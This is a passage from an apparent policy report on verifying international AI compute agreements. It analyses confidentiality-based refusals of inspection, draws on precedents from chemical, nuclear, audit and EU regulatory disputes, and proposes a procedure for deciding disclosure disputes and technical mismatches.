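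Daily commitments would have helped the agency detect missing or altered footage, but they could not have replaced the data lost at Karaj or given inspectors permission to watch the rest. An AI agreement that stored traffic under seal and left its use to later talks would have the same weakness. The inspectorate needs the right to check random samples from the first week without asking for consent each time, and the deletion date should not depend on other negotiations.

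## When confidentiality becomes a veto over measurement

Iran withheld its camera recordings to gain leverage in talks about sanctions. An AI operator would more likely withhold records on the grounds that they contain secrets, often truthfully. But a claim of secrecy can stop an inquiry whether or not it is true, and the inspectorate may be unable to check it.

A *confidentiality veto* is a claim of secrecy that ends the inspectorate's inquiry even though the operator offers no substitute evidence and faces no consequence for refusing. Many claims of secrecy are not vetoes. Suppose the inspectorate in the invented example wants to know whether a pod that the government customer rents trained a model, so it challenges an hour of the pod's records.

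| What the operator does | What the inspectorate learns | How this could become a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Redacts the customer's name and prompts | The rest of the record answers the question | The operator also removes the parts that would reveal training |
| Asks for three weeks' delay | The answer, three weeks later | The record expires in the meantime |
| Lets only the computers in the auditing environment read the record | A verdict | The operator also bars the computers that the inspectorate trusts |
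| Refuses, but offers other evidence | The answer, by another route | The other evidence cannot answer the question |
| Refuses, offers nothing and pays nothing | Nothing | This is a veto |

Refusing measurement does more damage than refusing disclosure. A record the operator won't disclose stays sealed on site, and someone can check it once the two sides have settled their dispute. But if the operator refuses to let an instrument record anything, there will be nothing to check even if it later loses the argument. The operator also has a weaker confidentiality case for refusing measurement, because it can encrypt the archive and take the recorder apart to check that it sends no data out of the building.

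### Why refusing has to cost something

The argument against a free refusal has three steps:

1. Honest and cheating operators can make the same claim of secrecy.
2. A cheater will refuse an inspection if refusing costs less than the inspection would.
3. If refusing is free, every cheater can refuse, and the rule restrains only operators that would have obeyed it anyway.

Some invented numbers show how high the cost has to be. Suppose an inspection would expose a cheater with 95% probability, and exposure would cost the cheater 100 units. The inspection then costs the cheater 95 on average, so refusing must cost at least 95. More generally, if refusing costs *R*, the probability of detection is *q* and exposure costs *L*, a cheater can expect to lose only

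$$\min(R,\ qL)$$

If the penalty for refusing measurement is 10, a cheater never has to risk a penalty larger than 10. Using better instruments to raise the probability of detection from 95% to 99% would make no difference.

A high penalty for refusing inspection is not enough, because honest operators also have something to lose from being inspected. Suppose an honest operator expects to lose 150 on average from leaks caused by an inspection. If the penalty were 95, it would still refuse, and the inspectorate would punish it for protecting its secrets. If another method of verification cut the expected loss from leaks to 5, the operator would cooperate.

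Cheaters have secrets too, so they add the cost of leaks to the risk of exposure:

| | Ordinary inspection | Alternative means |
|---|---|---|
| Honest operator's expected cost | 150 | 5 |
| Cheater's expected cost | 95 + 150 = 245 | 95 + 5 = 100 |
| Price of refusal at which both cooperate | 245 | 100 |

With alternative means, a much lower price is therefore enough, but only if they detect cheating about as well as the ordinary inspection does. If they caught a cheater 60% of the time, the cheater's expected cost would fall to 65, and breaking the rule would be more attractive.

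Alternative means of verification also make a refusal more informative. Suppose 5% of operators cheat and all of the cheaters refuse. If every honest operator also refuses, the chance that a refusing operator is cheating is still 5%. If only 1% of honest operators refuse the alternative, that chance rises to 84%.

### Doubts about the argument

Honest and cheating operators can both claim confidentiality, but the timing of the claim may help tell them apart. An operator that marks its secret areas before the inspectorate draws its sample cannot tailor its claim to that sample. The IAEA's model Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access than basic safeguards do, lets a state announce in advance where it might want to restrict access (NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

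A cheater can also plan ahead and put its secret work in the areas it intends to shield, so limiting the number of shielded pods slows a violation without preventing it. If the hypothetical facility could shield five of its 100 pods, those five could together perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a month and pass the EU's threshold in less than seven months.

A state that turns inspectors away also arouses suspicion, and its rival may respond by speeding up its own program, which could harm the state more than any fine. But this harm is hard to predict, it also falls on states with honest reasons for refusing, and a government that expects a decisive lead may not care.

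Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, discuss how governments get chemical companies to report what the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. They argue that reporting duties are "merely hortatory" without a penalty, and that a penalty helps only if the government devotes enough resources to enforcing it. At the time, a German company that failed to report risked a fine of up to 100,000 marks. In Canada, the maximum was $500,000 or five years in prison. Fines of that size would hardly matter to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, although its executives might worry about prison. As well as penalties, Tanzman and Kellman want governments to protect business secrets, since companies will then be more willing to report.

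Letting an operator refuse access to a single room without penalty does not necessarily defeat the rule, because inspectors may still have the chip count, the power readings or a whistleblower's report. Letting it refuse access to a whole site comes much closer to doing so, particularly if the operator can also refuse to provide those other kinds of evidence.

#### Secrets worth more than any inspection

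Some secrets may be so valuable that an honest state would accept any penalty to keep inspectors away. If a leak could reveal how a state commands its nuclear forces, a higher penalty for refusing inspection would punish the state without changing its decision.

British experience suggests that confidentiality rules out inspection less often than governments assume. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes four practice inspections at British military sites, in which inspectors could choose a limited number of places to see. The British government concluded that inspectors could work effectively without learning secrets, even at sites that stored nuclear weapons. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a country practicing on its own bases does not face foreign inspectors who might be spying.

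Where no form of inspection is acceptable, negotiators can exclude the activity openly. Greco reports that the United States refused intrusive inspections of its missile factories in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, citing national security. When an exclusion is written into the treaty, the other side can at least see what it is giving up and ask for something in return. For AI, a state could declare a separate military site with a fixed number of chips, and the agreement could assume that every chip is always training models. The inspectorate would still have to verify the number of chips.

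#### Whether states would sign without an exit

Governments seek ways to refuse inspections. Greco found that by 1991, US administration officials increasingly wanted a limited right to refuse them under the planned chemical weapons treaty, although mandatory inspections were supposed to be its cornerstone. Some developing countries had similar concerns about secrecy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a challenged state to give inspectors access, and 193 states have joined it. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which limits how far a state can use secrecy to restrict inspectors, was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. Many states will therefore accept a duty to allow inspection without a general right to refuse.

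The precedent is weaker for the United States and China, the states that matter most to AI. The model protocol's foreword lets each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including these two, choose which measures it will accept. States with large secret nuclear programs can therefore limit inspections more freely than states that have promised not to have them.

### How existing agreements treat refusal

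The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state, even if the site is undeclared. Under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional limits on searches. It may act to protect national security, but not "to conceal evasion of its obligations". If it gives less than full access, it must "make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of resolving the concern.

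The treaty also lists measures that a state may take under managed access, and most have an obvious equivalent in a data center:

| Chemical site | Possible equivalent in a data center |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and log off computers | Clear screens and whiteboards before inspectors arrive |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover new hardware but leave its cables visible |
| Test samples only for the presence of listed chemicals | Release only "training found" or "no training found" |
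| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings | Let inspectors choose a set number of pods |
| Admit only individual inspectors, in exceptional cases | Admit one inspector to a room with secret equipment |

Letting inspectors choose the pods preserves much of their ability to find a violation. If five of the 100 pods contained forbidden equipment and inspectors picked 20 at random, they would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If the operator picked the 20, the chance could be zero.

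The inspected state must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This makes the party that knows the secret responsible for finding a solution.

While the two sides negotiate access, inspectors can log and photograph vehicles that leave the site and inspect them under managed access. This prevents anyone from using the delay to truck evidence away, but inspectors may not search people who leave. That makes sense for tonnes of chemicals, but a technician could carry a 15-terabyte drive out in a pocket, so an AI agreement would need a stricter rule.

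A state's "reasonable effort" may also fail to satisfy the inspectors, even if it offers everything it can, and someone then has to decide whether it has done enough. Nobody knows how well the clause would work in such a dispute. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and others have held exercises. Routine inspections are much less confrontational, and British officials accompany the inspectors to help companies protect their secrets. The treaty is therefore not good evidence of how a suspected state would behave, although it is good evidence of what states will sign.

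#### The nuclear agreements

Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state can request managed access, which restricts what inspectors can do in order to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe, or prevent the spread of information useful for building nuclear weapons. The state can therefore influence how inspectors work, but the restrictions must not stop the agency from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities".

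Under the protocol, a state that cannot provide access to some locations away from declared nuclear sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "without delay, through other means". The protocol allows no such substitute on a declared site, where managed access may restrict a visit but not replace it. An AI agreement could make the same distinction between declared data centers and other suspicious buildings.

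An older IAEA model agreement, from 1972, covers documents that a state does not want to hand over. If the state asks, inspectors must be prepared to examine especially sensitive design information on its premises. The information can stay there as long as it remains available for "ready further examination". Without that condition, a state could destroy a drawing after one viewing, and inspectors could not re-examine it when they had better questions.

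On-premises viewing would protect some AI secrets better than others. Nobody can memorize 500 billion weights, but an engineer could easily remember a model's number of layers or an unusual training method. It is safer to have a computer in the auditing environment read the code and architecture.

#### A right to refuse, with conditions

The 1990 treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe gave states the right to refuse challenge inspections, but a state that refused had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. Greco explains that during other inspections, escorts could close "sensitive points" but had to declare whether any limited weapons were inside. They could also deny access to containers less than two meters wide, high or long.

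The size rule is useful because it depends on a physical fact rather than on anyone's honesty. The treaty limited large weapons such as tanks, which don't fit in a small box. A limit on power supply could serve the same purpose for AI. A room that receives at most 50 kilowatts can run only about 70 chips that draw 700 watts each. If inspectors could verify the room's power cables, they might not need to inspect its contents.

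The declaration about sensitive points is much weaker evidence, since a state that hides a tank can also lie about it. But it commits the state to a specific claim, and the state would be embarrassed if later evidence showed the claim was false.

#### The American exceptions

The United States added broader exceptions to both of its main inspection commitments. Its version of the Additional Protocol excludes access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to associated locations and information. The US government decides which activities qualify. The agreement does not oblige it to give the IAEA substitute evidence about an excluded site.

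This exclusion does little harm in a nuclear agreement. Everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, so inspectors are not trying to prove that it has none. The same clause would seriously weaken an AI agreement, because a secret military training run could be what the other side wants to rule out.

Even with the exclusion, ratification was slow. The United States signed the protocol in 1998. Four years later, a letter published with the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) recommended sending it to the Senate, and it entered into force only in 2009. This supports the view that some governments will not accept inspections without such an exclusion.

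Congress gave the president a similar power over chemical inspections in the law that implements the treaty. Since 1998, the president has been able to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The law does not require the president to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question, but the treaty does. A president who refused without offering an alternative would probably comply with domestic law while breaching an international obligation.

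On paper, both American exceptions nearly meet the definition of a veto. Other governments could still apply political pressure, and the treaty's duty to offer alternative means still applies, but no penalty is automatic. The United States would find it hard to keep such a clause in an AI agreement while denying one to China.

### Alternative means in a data center

Suppose the hypothetical operator will not let anyone check traffic from the five pods its government customer rents, even inside the auditing environment. The inspectorate wants to know whether the pods are training a large model.

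Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that requires no access to code. Inspectors would verify that a group of chips has only a narrow connection to the outside, wide enough for text but too narrow for the updates that chips exchange when they train together. Chips inside the group could still communicate quickly with one another and so run a model efficiently for users.

The five pods could pass 10²⁵ operations in less than seven months working together, but each would need about 32 months alone. If their outside connections carried only 100 megabits per second, sending one full set of updates for a 500-billion-weight model would take about 22 hours, while ordinary training exchanges updates many times an hour. The inspectorate would learn the bandwidth of the connections without seeing any traffic.

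This alternative may not work for long, because distributed training, which lets weakly connected chips train a model together, is improving. Scher and Thiergart list this progress among the main difficulties for verification. The limit also addresses only large training runs, so it would not help the inspectorate find out whether the pods run a banned model. The operator could accept the same limit on 20 pods to avoid revealing which of them the government rents.

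If the operator rejects every alternative, the agreement can still penalize the refusal. When the inspectorate accounts for the site's chip time, it could treat the pods it was not allowed to measure as if they had trained a single model at full speed, and count those operations against the site's limit.

The parties can impose this penalty without accusing the operator of lying, and it grows with the amount of computing the operator hides. But an operator far below its limit could refuse measurement for several months before the penalty had any effect, so the parties might also need a fee or a ban on installing more chips.

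### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

American regulators spent more than a decade trying to inspect auditors in China. They succeeded two years after Congress passed a law that penalized continued refusal.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on US exchanges. Its inspectors read audit work papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked and found. China would not allow this, citing its sovereignty and the risk that the papers contained state secrets. An audit firm that obeyed the American rules could therefore break Chinese law.

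In 2015, the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid $500,000 to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over audit papers they had failed to produce. After the settlement, they continued to audit listed companies, and the PCAOB still had no regular access.

#### The law of 2020

In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth about $310 million. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. In a notice reproduced by Justia (2021), the board explained that Congress had acted because authorities in a few places were denying the board the access it needed.

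If the board reported incomplete access for three consecutive years, the SEC would have to ban trading in the affected companies' securities. The ban would cover both exchange and over-the-counter trading, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*.

The law thus moved most of the burden from the audit firms, which could not change Chinese policy, to companies that the Chinese government wanted to succeed. The PCAOB also had to establish only whether it could do its work, not whether the secrecy claims were sincere.

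In December 2021, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. It signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities on August 26, 2022, according to its *All International Updates*. Earlier that month, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as the administrative burden, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits.

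#### The inspections and their aftermath

The board tested the agreement before declaring the dispute settled. Its staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB’s Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). TMTPost reports that the board chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. Inspectors saw complete work papers, kept the information they needed and could interview everyone who worked on the audits.

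On December 15, the board announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations. It said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", as quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. Hundreds of Chinese companies could keep their US listings for the time being.

The threat remained. According to an SEC statement reproduced by CCH, the board would reassess its access every year, and the 2022 decision restarted the three-year count. Two weeks later, Congress shortened the period to two years.

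The inspections also found problems in the audits themselves. The board planned to refer the deficiencies for further investigation and to begin regular inspections in 2023, according to Vedder's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report*. In July 2025, the board revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*.

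In early 2026, the arrangement was still producing inspection reports, but American officials had doubts about it. The PCAOB published reports, dated December 22, 2025, on Da Hua in mainland China and BDO in Hong Kong. On February 12, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the board's new members would look into suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

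One possible weakness is that inspectors see only what auditors put in their files. Chinese rules that took effect in March 2023 require companies to obtain approval before they give auditors documents containing state secrets. If a company withholds a document from its auditor on these grounds, American inspectors from the PCAOB won't find it in the audit papers and can't challenge the secrecy claim. No public evidence shows how often this happens.

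### Whether the same pressure would work for AI

The board had an obvious interest in crediting the law that strengthened it. Beijing also had other reasons to compromise in 2022, when Chinese share prices were weak and the economy was struggling. But the timing supports the board's explanation. Years of negotiation and modest fines had achieved little, and the breakthrough came as a trading ban approached.

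The value of the secrets probably mattered too. Audit papers can be sensitive, but few would change the military balance, and the companies with the most sensitive papers could leave the exchange. An AI laboratory's weights are worth far more, so an AI inspectorate could not reasonably expect to read complete records and keep copies. It would need other means of verification, which the PCAOB managed without.

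A national regulator could use much of the American approach by making a license, a government contract or permission to buy more chips depend on successful inspections. The operator would know in advance what it could lose, and the regulator would not have to prove that the operator was cheating. The US export rule that treats a data center's failure to answer questions as a red flag already works somewhat like this, although it concerns customers rather than computing.

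The United States and China would find it harder to put pressure on each other. In the audit dispute, the United States controlled something that Chinese companies wanted, and China was not asking to inspect American auditors. An AI agreement would also have to penalize American refusals. Access to advanced American chips gives Washington some leverage, but that leverage will shrink as China makes better chips.

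A side that refused an inspection could instead lose its own right to inspect the other. How much that would hurt depends on how much it values those inspections. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks an agreement that gives both countries early warning of large training runs could appeal to them if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that does expect such a monopoly would lose little by giving up the warnings, so the penalty would be weakest for the state with the strongest reason to cheat.

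The audit law was also slow, with two years between its adoption and the first complete inspections. That delay was tolerable because auditors keep their papers for years and an old fraud is still worth finding. But the hypothetical facility could pass 10²⁵ operations in about ten days, and its raw records might expire after 90 days. A penalty for refusing would therefore have to begin within days, and the operator would have to preserve the disputed records in the meantime.

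## Procedures for deciding disputes over disclosure

Before anyone can penalize a refusal, someone has to decide whether the operator had a good reason for it. The operator and the inspectorate may also disagree about what a failed check means, or about whether an earlier inspection leaked a secret. If an agreement doesn't address these questions before they arise, whichever side benefits from delay can keep negotiating.

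### Four disputes with different judges

| Question in dispute | Who can best decide | What they need to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record relevant to the rule? | A panel that knows the agreement | A description of the record | Narrow or withdraw the request |
| Is the record secret? | Its owner, unless the claim would stop the check | Sometimes the record itself | A less revealing way to check |
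| Is a technical mismatch a fault or a violation? | Engineers from both sides and a third party | Re-runs, settings and logs | Repair, or a closer investigation |
| Has a secret already leaked? | Investigators independent of the inspectorate | What left the facility, and who handled it | Discipline, new equipment, compensation |

Disputes over relevance should be rare for random checks, because the parties settle what is relevant when they agree what the sample covers. Disputes are more likely when inspectors ask for something extra, such as a technician's personnel file. A panel can usually decide whether the file is relevant from a description of it, without opening it.

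The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, treats information as confidential whenever the state that supplied it says so. Under its confidentiality policy, a state may not use this label "to conceal non-compliance" (OPCW, 2017). The OPCW can accept the label without argument because the label only determines how staff handle the information, and doesn't excuse the state from supplying it.

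An AI inspectorate could accept every claim that a record is secret and have the record checked in the auditing environment, where no inspector reads it. The parties would need a ruling only if the operator also objected to having the record checked there.

When an operator alleges a leak, the inspectorate is the main suspect, so someone else has to judge the allegation. Leak inquiries should also run separately from other inquiries. Otherwise, an operator embarrassed by a mismatch could allege a leak and demand that all checks stop until the leak inquiry ends.

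### How EU competition officials seal documents

In February 2003, European Commission officials searched the premises of Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals near Manchester for evidence of anticompetitive practices. The companies claimed that several documents were privileged, meaning legally protected as communications with lawyers. The officials could not decide about one memo on the spot, so they took copies away in a sealed envelope. They rejected the claim for other papers, including emails with a company lawyer, and added copies to their ordinary file.

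The companies sued. In its 2007 judgment, the EU's Court of First Instance set out how officials should handle such a dispute:

1. The company explains why the document is privileged without revealing its contents. It can refuse even a quick look if it gives reasons why a look would reveal them.
2. If the officials are not persuaded, they may seal a copy and take it with them unread.
3. The Commission issues a formal decision rejecting the claim, which the company can challenge in court.
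4. The Commission does not read the document until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

The court found that the officials had broken these rules but that none of the documents was privileged. Akzo appealed over the emails and lost in 2010, more than seven years after the search.

The judges foresaw that companies might claim privilege merely to gain time, and confirmed that the Commission could fine them for doing so. Since 2011, companies have also been able to ask the Commission's hearing officer to read a disputed document and suggest a solution. The hearing officer is separate from the investigating team but still works for the Commission.

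Sealing a disputed document stops the company from destroying it and the officials from using it while they argue, so neither side gains from the argument. AI records can stay in the building, because the inspectorate's commitment already fixes their contents. However, a seal preserves only evidence of the past. A cartel memo is as useful after seven years as on the day of the search, but an AI operator under suspicion could complete many training runs in that time.

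### Objections under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets much shorter deadlines. It lets approved researchers get internal data from very large online platforms to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base approves the researchers and sends the platform a request for the data.

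The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose at least one other way to provide the data, or other data that would be enough for the research. The regulator decides within another 15 days and, if it changes the request, sets a new deadline.

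A platform that doesn't respond still has to comply with the original request. Violations of the Act can cost up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate provision of the same article covers.

Two features would suit AI monitoring well. Objections must rest on one of a short list of reasons, which rules out vague ones, and must include an alternative. But the regulator rules on objections to its own request, which would not work between rival states. A platform can accept this because it can still go to court, while the United States and China have no court that they both trust.

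### The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission

The Chemical Weapons Convention created a standing body for disputes over leaks, the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, have backgrounds in fields such as law, the chemical industry, and military or data security. According to the OPCW, they serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, up to three in a row. The Commission considers disputes between a member state and the OPCW. It can also take cases that the conference of member states refers to it, or that two states agree to bring.

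A case normally starts with the organization's director-general, who must investigate whenever a state alleges a breach. Any unauthorized disclosure counts as a breach, regardless of intent or consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation too. If there is enough evidence against a staff member, the director-general can restrict that person's access while the investigation continues. A state dissatisfied with the result can take the case to the Commission.

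The Commission's current rules date from November 2022, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page. Under the previous version, the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), the Commission could require the parties to produce documents, order measures to protect evidence at an inspection site, hear third parties with a substantial interest, and appoint experts. If an expert had to see one side's secrets, that side was treated as consenting unless it objected within seven days.

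The Commission's power to settle a dispute is much weaker. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, issues a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only if the parties agree to arbitration. In that case, each party can name one member of a five-person panel, and the Commission picks the rest.

The procedure is also slow. Under the 2013 rules, the accused side had 30 days to reply, and the chair had to offer mediation within another 21. The mediator had 15 days to call a meeting once both sides had accepted the plan for it. After a hearing, the Commission had 30 days to issue its report. Those limits add up to 96 days, not counting the mediation or the hearing.

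A state that proves a leak may still receive little compensation. The OPCW's policy leaves compensation to national law or separate agreements, and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the organization from liability for breaches by its staff.

The Commission has apparently never decided a case. No one had called on it between its creation in 1997 and May 2016 (OPCW, 2016), and in 2024 it was still practicing on hypothetical disputes. That year, the OPCW's deputy director-general said its members were well equipped to fulfil their responsibilities "if called upon" (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). Staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which serves as the Commission's registry, helped with the 2024 exercise for the first time.

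This record is hard to interpret. Serious leaks may be rare, the director-general may resolve complaints quietly, or states may see little point in a procedure that can't bind anyone. The Commission is good evidence that many states will accept an international body for leak disputes, but not of how such a body would handle a serious dispute.

### Whether a mismatch is a fault or a violation

None of these three procedures was designed to decide whether a failed technical check is evidence of cheating. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch alone is not enough to establish whether someone tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case.

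Dismissing anomalies makes cheating safer, but Cankaya expects false alarms to destroy the agreement quickly if inspectors treat every bug as a deliberate violation. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programs as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

A single mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose faults cause mismatches in one in a thousand checks of honest work, and the inspectorate checks 300 pod-hours a month at the invented facility. An honest operator would then have at least one mismatch in about 26% of months, while an operator that secretly trained on one of its 100 pods all month would have at least one in about 96%. If 5% of operators cheat in this way, a month with at least one mismatch raises the probability of cheating from 5% to about 16%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A month with three or more raises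 it to about 90%.

The parties could agree that up to two unexplained mismatches a month carry no penalty. An honest operator would exceed that allowance about once every 23 years. But the cheater would stay within it in 36% of months, so someone still has to investigate each mismatch.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and investigation than the last, that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". He does not design the steps. He treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly political and out of scope, and asks readers what the field could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections.

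His requirement is probably too strict, because some faults, such as an error caused by a cosmic ray, leave no trace that anyone could find weeks later. The procedure therefore needs "unexplained" as a third possible result, with a consequence the parties have agreed in advance. Otherwise the side that benefits from doubt could keep the case open forever.

#### Other AI proposals

Other recent proposals concentrate on how to detect violations and respond to them. Baker and colleagues place verification after declarations and before any enforcement. A disputed result needs a further stage between verification and enforcement. The physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart favor could also help resolve disputes, since a visit to the machines might reveal the cause of a mismatch when software can't.

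*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya also works. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A council that starts with the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The response to violations would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could extend to disrupting a dangerous project by other means.

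Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. Disputes over secrecy would probably be common under their plan, because inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. The plan's council consists of the United States and China, which is politically realistic because neither country would let others decide matters this important. But the two are also the most likely opponents in a disclosure dispute, so their council could not be a neutral judge. It would be better suited to deciding what to do after someone else had established the facts.

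### A procedure for AI records

A workable procedure could combine parts of these models. It would start with the automatic preservation hold that follows a failed check, and the hold should last until the dispute ends.

#### The objection and the alternative

The operator would then have two days to object. It would choose a reason from a short list, such as "irrelevant to the rule", "another party's secret" or "danger to the site's security", and give the details only to the people who decide the dispute. It would also have to propose an alternative on the same form, because refusing without one should count against the operator.

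The deciders could be required to choose either the inspectorate's request or the operator's alternative, with no compromise allowed. Major League Baseball uses this method to settle salary disputes. It gives both sides a reason to be moderate, because an extreme proposal is likely to lose.

Inspectors can also make unreasonable requests. Random checks avoid this problem because nobody chooses the target. For targeted checks, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful safeguard. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote of all its members. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. An AI agreement could add a yearly limit on targeted requests and make the losing side pay the costs of a dispute.

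#### Biased judges

A perfectly neutral judge is unlikely to exist. The OPCW reported that its Confidentiality Commission elected Iran's serving ambassador to the organisation as chair in 2017. The commission's members from 2023 to 2025 included citizens of Russia, Ukraine and China, but not of the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity, but an American official would still hesitate to show a military secret to an Iranian ambassador, as would an Iranian official to an American one.

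A panel can balance its members' biases without eliminating them. Each side could name one member, and those two could choose a third from a list that both governments had vetted in advance. Nobody holds a security clearance from both the United States and China, so clearing the third member would mean that both governments agreed to let that person read certain records on site. Most rulings wouldn't require this access, because the panel can often judge whether an alternative is adequate without seeing the secret information.

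The parties should fill the list before any dispute and agree on an outsider who appoints members if one side refuses to. Otherwise, one side could stop cases from being heard by blocking appointments. The World Trade Organization's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

#### Delay

The panel needs a deadline of days. A single pod of the hypothetical facility, with 300 chips running at 40% of their peak, would reach the draft treaty's 10²² threshold in about 23 hours and its 10²⁴ ban in about 97 days. The 96 days allowed by the OPCW's rules would be almost enough for one pod to complete a banned run.

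Even a fast panel will be too late to prevent the smallest violations, so it should be able to impose temporary measures, such as a daily check of the suspected pod. This would be a small burden on an honest operator but would make it much riskier for a cheater to continue during the dispute.

#### Disclosure in steps

Each step in an investigation should reveal only a little more than the last, and the parties should take the next step only if a mismatch remains unexplained.

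| Step | What the inspectorate learns | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run a backup copy on other hardware | "Resolved" or "not resolved" | 1 bit |
| Find which setting caused the mismatch | Weights, software, batch size or other | 2 bits |
| Check 20 more random hours from the same pod | How many fail | 4.4 bits |
| Let a cleared expert read the record on site | Answers to ten yes-or-no questions | 10 bits |
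| Let a joint team examine the machines | A short written finding | Thousands of bits |

The 20 extra hours are especially worthwhile. If faults spoil one check in a thousand, there is only a 2% chance that at least one of the 20 will fail by accident. If the pod spent half its time on secret training, the chance that all 20 would pass is about one in a million. The test is poor at detecting a violation that lasted a single hour. A systematic mistake in an honest operator's logs could make many hours fail.

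#### Silence, refusal and defiance

The agreement should specify what happens if the operator misses a deadline or rejects every alternative. Courts sometimes draw an *adverse inference*, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. This is fair only if that party controlled the evidence, had a duty to keep it and had a reasonable way to provide it.

International judges cannot be relied on to draw such an inference by themselves. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders about a passage of warships through Albanian waters. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. An AI agreement should therefore state the inference explicitly and keep it narrow. It would be fair to conclude from a refusal that the operator has not shown that the pod did only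 inference, but not that the operator trained a secret model.

A powerful state can also ignore the ruling, as the two states that matter most to AI have both done in other disputes. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. China refused to take part in the arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award.

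A ruling can still have an effect if its consequences don't require the loser's cooperation. The other side could count unexplained chip time against the agreed limit, suspend the loser's inspection rights or stop selling the loser chips. These measures would not force a determined government to comply, but the ruling would establish that the other side was responding to a violation of the procedure rather than starting the dispute.

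#### Remedies for leaks

No remedy can make a leaked secret confidential again, and the OPCW's exemption from liability gives a state little reason to trust it with valuable information. In an AI agreement, each side could instead deposit money with a third party and lose some of it if investigators traced a leak to its inspectors or equipment. The deposit would rarely be worth as much as a leading model's weights, but it would give each side a financial reason to supervise its own people.

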